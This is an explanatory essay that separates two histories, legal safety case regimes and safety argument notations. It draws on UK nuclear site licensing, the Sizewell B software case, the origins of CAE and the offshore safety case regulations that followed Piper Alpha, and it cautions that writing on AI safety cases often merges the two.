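# Safety case regulation and safety argument notations: two histories that AI writing merges

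## What "safety case" means in law and in engineering research

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a hazardous activity or system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in the 1950s, became a legal requirement there under 1965 legislation, and spread to chemical plants, offshore oil and gas platforms and railways. In the 1990s engineering researchers developed methods for setting out a safety argument step by step, often as a diagram, and also called the result a safety case. Companies that build advanced AI have since adopted the term. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

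The phrase can therefore refer to a body of law, a document or a way of drawing arguments. A *safety case regime* is the body of law that requires an operator to produce a safety case and a regulator to examine it, accept or reject it, and enforce it. The *safety case* in the narrow sense is what the operator writes, usually a large set of documents. An *argument notation* is a set of symbols and rules for showing how evidence supports a claim about safety. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, are both widely used. British nuclear engineers wrote safety cases in plain prose for decades before either notation existed. Engineers today can also draw GSN diagrams for products that no regulator will examine.

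Feakins and colleagues point out that founding papers on AI safety cases justify the idea by its use in safety-critical industries. Confusing the two meanings of "safety case" matters here because accident figures, or other evidence of success under a legal regime, can be cited as evidence for using a diagram. Someone who adopts only the notation may then expect results that depended on a regulator with the power to refuse.

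### Goals, rules and the duty holder

Safety law can prescribe specific actions, or it can set goals and leave people to work out how to meet them. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by a former British regulator, gives examples of both from factory law. Under prescriptive regulations made in 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 is an example of *goal-setting regulation*. It required employers to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely, and left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Its wording restated law from the early 1900s, so goal-setting was not new. Many people credited the prescriptive power press rules, together with the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that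 anyone had researched the causes in detail.

In 1972 a government-appointed committee under Lord Robens, reviewing health and safety law, recommended that regulations should generally set goals and leave the methods open. It also argued that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, and that controls should be in proportion to the risk, with cost as a legitimate consideration. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces much later thinking to this report. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 built on the committee's principles. The person or company that carries the legal duty is the *duty holder*, normally the operator or licensee in high-hazard industries.

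*Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, points out that the Act did not require anyone to write a safety case. That requirement came industry by industry. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), began drafting rules for sites with major hazards. Before these became law, an accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive that drew on the British ideas. Britain put the directive into effect in 1984, requiring manufacturers to prepare a written safety report on their dangerous substances, the installation and its management system, possible major accidents, and the measures to prevent them and limit their effects. Wilkinson treats these safety reports as safety cases under another name.

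A safety case regime requires more than goal-setting. Writing for an American audience, Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University lists five features of such a regime in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012): a framework for managing hazards, workforce involvement, a requirement to make the case to the regulator, a competent and independent regulator, and a general duty of care on the operator. The United States already had the first two for onshore process industries, where employers had to analyse their hazards and consult their employees. But American regulators did not judge an operator's plans before the operation began, so Hopkins concluded that the country had no safety case regime.

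A regulator that finds serious shortcomings may prohibit the activity. According to Wilkinson, once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator's own description of how it will manage the hazards becomes binding, and running the installation in any other way is an offence. The operator has in effect written prescriptive rules for itself. Inspectors then have to check the site against the document, because the two can differ. Wilkinson reports that some well-managed installations submitted poor safety cases, while some poor installations submitted safety cases that made conditions look better than they were.

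Hopkins thinks a safety case without independent scrutiny "may not be worth the paper it is written on". His example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case received only internal approval. None of his five features concerns the form in which the operator presents its argument.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The duty holder must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The word "reasonably" makes cost relevant, and the law expects the duty holder to spend more money on controlling greater risks. According to Hopkins, the leading legal interpretation requires the duty holder to adopt an effective precaution unless its cost would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

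Hopkins admits that this is vague. Courts may look to good industry practice, and an operator that falls short of it will have difficulty defending itself. Following industry practice does not guarantee a successful defence, because a safer method may still have been reasonably practicable. Hopkins cites the 1982 case of *Martin v Boulton and Paul* for this point.

Some analysts have wanted a more exact test. They estimate how many lives a safety measure would save, multiply by a money value for each life, and reject the measure if its cost outweighs the benefit (or, on some versions, grossly outweighs it). The British regulator promoted this method when offshore safety cases came in, but later moved back towards relying on good practice. Hopkins objects on moral grounds, because published estimates of the value of a life differ so much between countries that a pipeline company could use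 them to justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan.

Wilkinson has a more practical worry, that engineers use numerical risk assessment to draw conclusions that the data on equipment failures don't support. On one offshore gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block, and the numerical assessment indicated that the risk did not warrant any change. Moving the pipe or building a separate accommodation platform was not reasonably practicable. But good engineering practice supported several other measures, and the platform got stronger blast walls, an automatic pressure-release system and stronger pipe supports.

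ALARP also gives the regulator more leverage than a narrower duty would. One part of American law imposes a general duty that covers only hazards "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". Hazardous plants rely on several layers of defence, so the absence of one, such as an automatic cut-out, rarely makes a death likely. The American duty is therefore hard to enforce against an operator that omits the cut-out. Under ALARP, the regulator has a strong case if cut-outs are good industry practice.

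### From narrative to structured argument

The contents of a safety case vary between industries. According to Rushby, it usually describes the system or activity, its surroundings, and the management system that keeps it safe. It also includes evidence that the operator has identified and controlled the risks and that the remaining risk is acceptable, proof of compliance with the relevant laws and standards, and independent assurance that the evidence suffices. Some older British nuclear installations had safety cases running to thousands of separate documents. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of safety cases comes from preparing them. While writing its case, one offshore operator found excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications.

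In *Safety Case Development*, a York paper from the mid-1990s, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported having to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning. The argument often proved convincing, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". Safety argument notations are a response to this problem.

They share a simple scheme. A *claim* states the property the writer wants to establish. *Evidence* consists of observations and records, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim, usually through smaller claims. Rushby gives the example of arguing that an element of an aircraft is safe by considering each mode of operation: in the air, on the ground, and in transition between the two. Safety in each mode becomes a subclaim that needs its own support. This step works only if there are no other modes,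 and writing out the argument makes that assumption explicit.

Such an argument can strongly support its top claim but cannot prove safety, because the evidence is always incomplete. For example, nobody can test every path through even moderately large software.

Most other methods of assurance leave the argument unstated. For example, the guidelines for the most critical software on commercial aircraft set 71 objectives that developers must meet, but don't explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. Rushby notes that writers can present an argument in structured text or formal logic instead of a diagram, and Holloway's NASA working paper, *Safety Case Notations*, offers five text-based alternatives for people who do not think in pictures. The graphical notations GSN and CAE differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows. The methods for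 using them differ more, with CAE placing more emphasis on the written justification of each step and GSN on the overall structure.

Rushby divides the history into three stages. The first was *safety cases*, narratives about the design and operation of a plant and how its operator dealt with the hazards. The second was *structured safety cases*, which set out the argument explicitly, from the top claim down to the evidence. The idea arose in British nuclear work in the late 1970s and acquired its present meaning in the 1990s. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), a shorter paper, he links this change to the growing role of computer control in the systems. The third stage is *assurance cases*, which apply the same structure to other properties, such as security or harm to the environment.

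Rushby describes a steady evolution in which rule-makers delegate more and more to developers. Early laws specified both the hazard and the remedy. Later guidelines specified the evidence developers were asked to provide, and with a structured case, developers choose the evidence and justify their choice. This is a persuasive history of what safety cases contain, but it does not show that the legal powers behind the early cases apply wherever a structured case is used. Some regulators ask for a structured argument, but a developer can produce a complete assurance case, in Rushby's sense, that no outside body has the power to reject.

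### One phrase, many definitions

Some years earlier, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, remarked in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that different definitions "seem to be rife". To avoid confusion, she restricts "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe and uses "assurance case" as the general term. She traces the term "safety case" to the HSE, but the practice is older than the HSE, which dates from the 1970s.

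In 2017, Patrick Graydon of NASA wrote a short paper called *The Many Conflicting Visions of 'Safety Case'* and another on "schools of thought" in safety argumentation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins draw on both in *Safety Cases* (2020), and ask whether the schools make incompatible demands and whether safety cases can do everything their advocates claim. The boundary of the document is also unsettled. They ask, for instance, whether a simulation of a hazard is part of the safety case or an input to it.

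Some definitions of a safety case specify a notation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats the safety case as an argument in the form of a GSN model plus the documents the model refers to. British offshore law does not require a safety case to include a GSN model.

The word "goal" also has two meanings. In goal-setting law, it is an outcome that the state requires of the duty holder, while in GSN it is a claim that the writer of the argument sets out to support. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, uses "goal-based" in the second sense, for a case built from claims, arguments and evidence. Rushby uses the term in the legal sense when writing, in the context of the Robens Report, that the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended "goal-based safety cases". A reader trained on GSN could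 easily read it in the GSN sense.

### What would show that each one works

According to Wilkinson, the ultimate test of a regime is whether it makes major incidents less frequent. Because these incidents are rare, it takes a long time to tell. Hopkins quotes a 2006 study for the HSE, which reported that there was no direct evidence that the British regime for onshore chemical sites was reducing the risk of major accidents, and that statistically robust evidence would not be expected for such rare events.

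A notation calls for a different kind of test, and Habli and colleagues sketch one for airborne software. It would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that existing aviation guidelines require. The researchers would first assess how well engineers understood and controlled the ways software failures contribute to hazards, then examine safety events due to software over five years of operation. The results would be of little help in deciding whether a regulator should have the power to close a refinery.

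| | Safety case regime | Argument notation |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | The state, by statute and regulations | Nobody by default; a developer chooses it, or a customer, standard or regulator asks for it |
| What it obliges | The duty holder must identify major hazards, reduce the risk to ALARP, justify this to the regulator, and then operate as the accepted case describes | The writer must state the claims and show, by the rules of the notation, what supports each one |
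| Who can say no | The regulator, which can reject the case or prohibit the activity | Nobody, on the strength of the notation alone; a reviewer can only criticise the argument |
| When it began | 1965 for nuclear sites, 1984 for onshore chemical sites, 1992 for offshore platforms | The 1990s, at York and Adelard |
| What would count as evidence that it works | Fewer or less severe major accidents than under another form of regulation, after allowing for other changes in the industry | Better understanding of hazards, or fewer failures, than prose or checklists achieve on comparable systems |

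## UK nuclear licensing, and the notation that came out of it

Britain's nuclear industry produced the first safety case regime and, a generation later, one of the two main argument notations. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material. Rushby dates the use of safety cases for nuclear designs to the aftermath of the fire. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 gave the practice a legal basis, and British nuclear sites still operate under the Act.

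### The site licence and its conditions

An operator needs a site licence under the Act before it can run a nuclear installation. The licence has 36 standard conditions, including ones on marking the site boundary and disposing of nuclear waste. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licences and enforces the conditions. Its predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), was part of the HSE.

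The duty to have a safety case comes from these conditions. For any operation that may affect safety, Condition 23 obliges the licensee to "produce an adequate safety case to demonstrate the safety of that operation". The wording appears in ONR's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which ONR replaced in June 2026 with *Safety Cases* (2026) without fundamentally changing the standards it expects. Condition 14 covers the licensee's arrangements for producing safety cases, and Condition 15 its arrangements for reviewing them. Other conditions require adequate documents to justify safety when the licensee builds, commissions, modifies or decommissions a plant.

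Most of the conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the duty holder, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* on Condition 14. The regulator's inspectors therefore have to judge whether a case is "adequate". They use ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* to support that judgement, but the principles do not replace it.

ONR expects a licensee to have an adequate safety case before a project moves to its next stage, because some mistakes are very hard to undo. For example, before construction begins, ONR wants confidence that the plant's layout will not prevent safe operation. At the design stage the case consists mostly of intentions, principles and claims, but by the time the plant operates it needs developed arguments and evidence.

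After that, the licensee must review the whole case periodically, and ONR wants a robust justification for any interval longer than ten years. The review compares the plant with current standards, looks for ageing, and checks that the documents still match the equipment. In ONR's example timetable, inspectors give the licensee their findings about nine months after it submits the review, and ONR confirms its view and its intentions for the facility at about one year. ONR can also order a review, and it expects a licensee that discovers a major shortfall to act at once, without waiting for the review to end.

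Hospitals, universities and factories that work with radiation do not need a nuclear safety case. They mostly control the risk through assessments under general radiation and workplace rules. When similar work on a licensed site has no significant effect on nuclear safety, ONR usually accepts compliance with those rules as enough to meet Condition 23.

### What a nuclear safety case contains

In *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), a history of the subject, Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop of Adelard describe the core of a nuclear safety case. The operator analyses the faults and hazards that could injure people on or off the site, then has to demonstrate that its engineering and procedures keep the combined frequency of such events acceptably low. For safety equipment, this means showing compliance with engineering standards and, where practicable, estimating reliability numerically.

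Many licensees connect these two tasks in a table called a fault schedule. For each fault that could start an accident, the table gives its expected frequency, the consequences if nothing intervened, the safety function that has to work, and the equipment or human action that provides it. If a coolant pump fails, for example, the safety function is cooling, and the protection might be an automatic shutdown and a standby pump. An inspector can read along the row and judge whether the protection matches the danger. ONR also expects *defence in depth*, which means successive levels of protection, as independent of each other as practicable, so that if one fails, another can make up for it.

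The fault analysis determines the plant's safe operating limits, maintenance schedule, staff training and emergency arrangements. Operators work within these limits even if they never read the analysis. In a submission to a government review of nuclear power, the Health and Safety Commission called the safety case a "living dossier" behind every safety-related decision the licensee makes.

Engineers at first wrote safety cases as narratives, so readers had to find the argument for themselves. That was probably easier while the evidence concerned pipes, pumps and steel, which experienced reviewers already knew how to judge.

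### Sizewell B and the problem of software

In the late 1970s Britain was considering a change from its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors, whose construction had suffered delays and overruns, to the American pressurised water reactor. The American design relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Rushby reports that engineers working on the British safety case realised they had no good way to include computer systems in it. They decided that the case should contain an explicit argument explaining how the evidence showed that the design met its safety goals. Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, eventually used the design.

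Software is hard to justify as safe because it fails differently from machinery. Engineers can test many copies of a valve, count the failures, and estimate how often the next copy will fail. Software, which does not wear out, fails when a situation exposes a mistake in the program, and every copy contains the same mistake. The protection systems at Sizewell B had four redundant channels, and a safety action needed the votes of two. This arrangement guards well against a broken component, but if all four channels run the same faulty program, they can all fail together.

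Testing can support only a limited claim about such a system. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time the reactor needs it. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which stays above 1% until *n* reaches about 46,000. A tester who wants to be 99% confident that the system is at least this reliable therefore needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. A claim of 1 failure in 100,000 requires about 460,000. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, and the tester has to notice every failure.

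According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the practical limits of testing technology cap such claims at 1 in 10,000. Researchers at NASA and elsewhere investigated these limits in the early 1990s. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as analysis of the code. They then have to explain why the test results, code analyses and records of how the programmers worked show that the system is safe.

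The regulator, the NII, could withhold consent until it received a satisfactory answer. In October 1991 the energy minister, David Heathcoat-Amory, told Parliament that the NII would not consent to the operation of the protection software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The software was part of the primary protection system, and Sizewell B also had a secondary system that did not depend on computers.

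The inspectors wanted a robust demonstration of excellence in production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards. None of these demands concerned the form of Nuclear Electric's argument. British regulators later adopted a similar general principle for safety software, calling for "production excellence" and separate "confidence-building" measures.

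By December 1992 the inspectors had been meeting for several years with American, Canadian and French regulators who had experience of such systems, according to Hansard (1992). Comparing the software with international standards was only one part of their assessment. Nuclear Electric also carried out extensive reviews of the code from the American supplier, Westinghouse. Part of the work came after the programmers had finished. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers static analysis, the examination of a program without running it.

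### From Sizewell B to a published method

Bloomfield and Bishop trace the method that became CAE to their involvement, with their colleague Froome, in the primary protection system at the time of the Sizewell B public inquiry. They first documented the ideas in SHIP, a research project funded by the European Commission under a programme on major industrial hazards. They then developed them in QUARC, part of the British nuclear industry's safety research programme. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) lists Nuclear Electric, Scottish Nuclear, Magnox Electric and British Nuclear Fuels among QUARC's funders. All four were nuclear companies that needed to satisfy the NII.

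These companies had commercial reasons to want better arguments. Bishop and Bloomfield give the example of the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, where assessing the software in the computer-based protection system took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it did. The assessment delayed the start of the reactor and cost the owner many millions of dollars in lost income. They advised planning the safety case while designing the system. A simple design that uses components with a known history and comes with readily available evidence costs the operator less to justify.

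In 1998 Adelard published the ASCAD manual, a guide to developing safety cases, which Bloomfield and Bishop still described in 2010 as the only one of its kind. The manual used a good deal of nuclear research, including work on keeping safety cases up to date and estimating worst-case reliability. Its guidance on building arguments drew on safety cases for reactor pressure vessels, so the nuclear influence went beyond software. Researchers at York developed GSN in the 1990s. The Ministry of Defence added a requirement for software safety cases to one of its standards in 1997.

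Adelard's manual defined a safety case as a documented body of evidence that gives "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Health and Safety Commission's definition referred to a licensee and to reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Adelard's mentioned no licensee, regulator or legal test, which made the method easy to use in other industries and countries.

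The evidence for this history comes from only a few people. Bloomfield and Bishop helped to create the method, and their company sells software for it. Rushby thanks Bloomfield for information about the history, so his account does not independently confirm theirs. The 1998 paper was written much closer to the events and supports the sequence from SHIP to the nuclear research programme. The claim that the idea of an explicit argument goes back to the late 1970s relies more on memory.

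Operators and the regulator still share research on control systems. EDF's *Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum (CINIF)* (2025) describes a joint body whose members include the licensees and ONR. It has a budget of £675,000 a year and has delivered more than 800 reports since 2003.

### One software claim in CAE

In the 1998 version of the method, a rule of inference justifies each step from the evidence to a claim. Later versions offer five standard ways of moving from a claim to what supports it, which ONR's 2022 guide summarises as refine, substitute, divide, calculate and terminate.

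Bishop and Bloomfield suggest giving each component a time budget to argue that a system responds in time. For example, an engineer could use this method to justify the claim that a reactor's shutdown system responds quickly enough.

The engineer first *refines* the claim to specify that the system sends the shutdown signal within 200 milliseconds of a sensor reading crossing its safety limit. That figure has to come from the fault analysis, which shows how long shutdown can safely be delayed. The engineer then *divides* the claim by type of reading, with one subclaim for high pressure and another for low coolant flow. Together, the two subclaims are equivalent to the refined claim only if no other reading should trigger a shutdown.

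For high pressure, the engineer *calculates* the total delay. If the sensor circuit takes at most 40 milliseconds, the software at most 100 and the output circuit at most 30, the system takes at most 170, provided nothing else causes a delay.

The engineer now has to support the claim that the program in the reactor never takes more than 100 milliseconds. Because the analysts studied a copy of the program in their office, the engineer *substitutes* a claim about the copy for the claim about the installed program, and has to show that the two programs are the same. Nuclear Electric faced a harder version of this problem. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two of its staff on demonstrating that source code, the text that programmers write, was equivalent to the contents of the memory chips. Finally, the engineer *terminates* this branch with evidence, such as a report showing that the program's slowest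 path takes 92 milliseconds.

The arithmetic in this example is trivial. Mistakes are more likely in the conditions attached to each step, such as a missing type of reading, an unnoticed source of delay, or a difference between the copy and the installed program.

Bishop and Bloomfield also recommend supporting important claims with a second, independent argument, so that the claim still has support if one argument is flawed. Here the engineer could base the second argument on timing the complete system in tests. But if the 200-millisecond limit is wrong, both arguments will support the wrong claim. Only the fault analysis can show whether the limit is right, so a CAE argument about software cannot replace the rest of a nuclear safety case.

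### Toulmin and the quarrel over logic

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a similar model of argument in 1958, in which a "warrant" explains why a piece of evidence supports a claim. In the timing example, the delays of the three components are evidence about the total, and the warrant for adding them is that the steps happen one after another with nothing in between. Bloomfield and Bishop call their own work similar to Toulmin's but "developed somewhat independently". Rushby believes Toulmin influenced some of the pioneers and regards Toulmin's continuing popularity in the field as unfortunate.

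Rushby's reason is that logic lets people check an argument's reasoning without knowing its subject. If A implies B, and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin gave up this separation because he was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks safety engineers may need to adapt classical logic to uncertain evidence but should not abandon it. In the timing example, his approach suggests adding "there are no other delays" as a premise. The conclusion then follows by arithmetic, and reviewers can concentrate on whether the premise is true.

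Bloomfield and Bishop prefer to explain such matters in prose, because they think that context and assumptions are often too complicated for a diagram and that reasoning can rarely be reduced to a flow chart. Rushby's approach has the advantage that a missing premise leaves a visible gap in the deduction. But it does not help an engineer decide whether a premise is true, which is the difficult part for the timing claim. After writing out the premises, the engineer could still use a page of prose to defend each one.

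Bloomfield and Bishop admit that engineers normally break down claims very informally and seldom make the argument explicit. Even when engineers use a notation, much of their reasoning may stay in the narrative or go unwritten.

### What ONR asks for today

ONR accepts CAE but does not require it. It expects every safety case to set out a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. The 2026 guide states that inspectors "should not insist upon the use of any specific approach or notation". Inspectors should judge whether the licensee has demonstrated safety through logical argument and evidence, which the licensee can do in ordinary prose.

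ONR discussed CAE at greater length in 2022, in an appendix that the new guide omits. It thought a "CAE mindset" could help licensees decide what they were trying to show, find gaps, and plan evidence they had yet to produce. A formal CAE structure seemed easier to apply to engineering systems than to complex safety analysis, for which specialists already had good techniques. ONR also reported that licensees had gained little from programmes that started with the software tools and neglected the reasoning. It warned that a detailed structure could give an illusion of rigour, and referred inspectors to the review of the Nimrod aircraft accident.

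Seven European nuclear regulators recommend CAE for safety-critical software if the applicant is preparing a structured justification, according to *Understanding, assessing and justifying I&C systems*, a paper on instrumentation and control. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes its published framework for assessing nuclear control software as using claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard reports that the nuclear industry now uses CAE widely. None of this makes CAE a licence condition.

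The legal history and the history of notation therefore overlap. Nuclear licensing created a demand for better arguments about software, and nuclear companies paid for part of the research that produced CAE. The notation work also influenced regulation. ONR's 2026 definition of a safety case begins "a structured argument, supported by evidence", whereas its 2022 definition began with the totality of the documents.

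The licensing regime does not depend on the notation. Licensing under the 1965 Act had been running for well over a decade when engineers began to ask for an explicit argument, and for more than thirty years when Adelard published its manual. In its early years, the regime relied on narrative safety cases and inspectors. Today, a licensee with an inadequate safety case is in breach of Condition 23 even if the case includes a good CAE diagram.

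Adelard, now part of the consultancy NCC Group, also advises ONR on AI. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examined whether existing nuclear regulation suited AI and machine learning. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) considers how regulators could safely allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. A companion route map (ONR, March 2026) sets out suggested elements of an assessment framework and a programme of further work. It relates the risk of deploying an AI system to the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Adelard supported the development of both 2026 reports.

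These research reports do not change the licence conditions, but ONR's 2026 guide adds one expectation about AI. A duty holder that uses AI to draft a safety case, compile its arguments or carry out safety analysis should be open about where and how it did so, and should make sure the material is fit for purpose. ONR describes this as an initial expectation, pending a revision of its safety assessment principles.

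## The UK offshore safety case regulations of 1992

The offshore oil and gas industry got its safety case regime after its worst accident. On the night of 6 July 1988, staff on Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed this caused a gas leak (Hansard, 1990). The gas exploded and damaged the platform's safety systems. The fires then burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which at first fed the blaze with several hundred kilograms of fuel per second (Pape, 1992). The heat weakened the supports until much of the platform collapsed into the sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers.

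### What Cullen recommended

Cullen's report appeared in November 1990, and the government immediately accepted all 106 of its recommendations. The main source here for the rules the report criticised is Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Barrell headed HSE's new Offshore Safety Division at the time.

The main offshore statute was passed in 1971, after a drilling rig, the Sea Gem, collapsed. It gave each installation a manager with powers like those of a ship's master. Separate sets of regulations dealt with operations, emergency procedures, and construction and survey. Two government departments, Energy and Transport, shared responsibility for safety. The 1984 rules that required onshore chemical plants to write safety reports did not apply offshore.

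Cullen wanted a specialist division of HSE as the single regulator, and goal-setting regulations to replace the existing ones. According to Barrell, the new regime had to avoid examining particular items of hardware or particular activities in isolation. Piper Alpha illustrates the problem, because the missing valve, the night staff's decision to restart the pump, and the pipelines that fed the fire were all parts of one accident.

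Cullen's first recommendation was that the law should oblige operators to send the regulator a safety case for every installation. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes this and several related recommendations. The operator had to demonstrate that it had identified the major hazards and provided appropriate controls, and that its safety management system was adequate. It also had to audit that system regularly. The regulator would review some of the operator's audits and carry out others itself.

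Cullen also recommended that the regulator should formally accept each case, whereas the onshore rules only required a company to provide certain information. Barrell defended the change against critics who he believed had misunderstood Cullen's intentions. He thought it would be inconsistent to make an operator demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and then not judge the demonstration. He also thought offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they are unusually exposed and isolated.

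### Three versions of the regulations

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force in May 1993 and required safety cases at several stages in an installation's life, including design, operation and abandonment. The operator had to show that it had reduced the risks from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), all 216 cases for existing installations arrived by the November 1993 deadline. From the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to operate any installation without an accepted case.

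*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 regulations in April 2006. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued to accompany them, explains the changes. Operators no longer needed a safety case for a design. Instead, they sent HSE an earlier notification, which it commented on without formally accepting. The new regulations dropped the specific requirement for numerical risk assessment. They also no longer required operators to demonstrate that risks were ALARP, but to demonstrate compliance with safety law as a whole. HSE said this did not lower the standard, because ALARP remained a key feature of the underlying legislation.

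The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico led to a European directive, which Britain implemented through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. These added major environmental incidents to the accidents an operator must consider. For oil and gas, HSE now acts jointly with the Secretary of State as the "competent authority". Amendments have since extended the regulations to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen production. Thompson and Taylor count 41 regulations in the 2015 version, compared with 17 in the 1992 version, and doubt that anyone checked whether the additions reduced accidents.

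### From submission to enforcement

Under the 2015 regulations, the duty holder is the operator for a production platform and the owner for other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs. The oil field's licence holder must make sure that the operator it appoints can do the job.

The operator of a new platform first sends the authority a design notification, early enough to take account of any comments. It then prepares the safety case. Regulation 16 sets out what the case must demonstrate:

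- The management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, including in work by contractors.
- There are adequate arrangements for auditing that system, by someone sufficiently independent of it.
- The duty holder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident.
- It has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

The operator must submit the case at least six months before operation begins, and may not operate the platform until the authority has accepted it. The owner of a drilling rig must submit its case three months before moving the rig into position, unless the authority allows a shorter period.

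Acceptance means the authority finds the demonstrations sufficient. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide to how it judged cases under the earlier regulations, lists four kinds of deficiency: a management system unlikely to ensure compliance, audits unlikely to achieve their purpose, a hazard analysis too poor to support decisions about risk, and reasonably practicable measures to reduce risk that have not been taken.

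HSE's interim evaluation describes how it assessed safety cases in the first two years. Assessors put their concerns to the duty holder in "issue notes". By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on problems that the duty holder had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 on problems that might prevent it. In a sample of cases, about 10 per cent of notes led to tangible safety improvements, such as engineering changes, and the rest led to clarification or further information. Individual changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case, and the rig left the British market, after HSE found that the owner had not shown the risks to be tolerable and was not committed to upgrading.

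HSE had accepted 89 cases by then, and no dispute had gone as far as a formal review of a refusal. HSE refused few cases outright, but its power to refuse could still have influenced companies. Its policy was to give duty holders a chance to resolve each problem first, and it thought that companies improved their installations in advance because they expected scrutiny.

If an accepted safety case sets out a procedure that may affect safety or the environment, departing from that procedure is an offence. The duty holder has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. It also has a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and another person's breach of the duty to cooperate caused the failure.

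The duty holder must review the whole case at least every five years, and must have it accepted again before making a material change to it. Under the regulations, the regulator can order a review at any time or direct the duty holder to revise the case. If it does not accept the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against major accidents insufficient. Thompson and Taylor understate these powers when they write that a case, once accepted, is accepted for the life of the installation, and that the regulator can then comment only on material changes and failures to comply.

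Separate provisions require the duty holder to list the parts of the installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. An independent verifier then examines these parts, tests them where appropriate and reports any defects. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the verification scheme.

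### A gas release on one platform

For example, one part of an operator's safety case for a fixed platform with 100 people on board might cover a large gas leak from a compressor. The platform figures are illustrative, but the limits and money values come from HSE's 2006 principles.

HSE expects operators to analyse sequences of events as well as single failures. One of its examples is a gas release followed by a failure to isolate the leaking equipment. Isolation means closing valves on both sides of the leak, so that only the gas trapped between them can escape.

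The operator estimates that a large leak will happen once in 20 years, and that isolation will fail 4 times in 100. An uncontrolled leak should therefore occur about once in 500 years. If a quarter of these ignite, a major fire should occur about once in 2,000 years. If such a fire kills 20 people on average, the expected number of deaths is 20 divided by 2,000, or 0.01 a year.

A worker spends half the year on board and has a 1 in 5 chance of dying if the fire happens during that time. The worker's annual risk of death from this sequence is 1/2,000 × 1/5 × 1/2, which is 1 in 20,000.

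The operator then adds the worker's risks from other major accidents and from ordinary accidents at work. Suppose the total is 4.5 in 10,000 a year. HSE notes that the offshore industry has typically treated 1 in 1,000 as the maximum tolerable risk of death in a year, so this hypothetical platform is within the limit. HSE's interim evaluation includes a real platform, dating from 1978 and with 214 people on board, that exceeded the limit before remedial work. Its safety case put the individual risk at 2.2 in 1,000 before the work and 0.52 in 1,000 afterwards.

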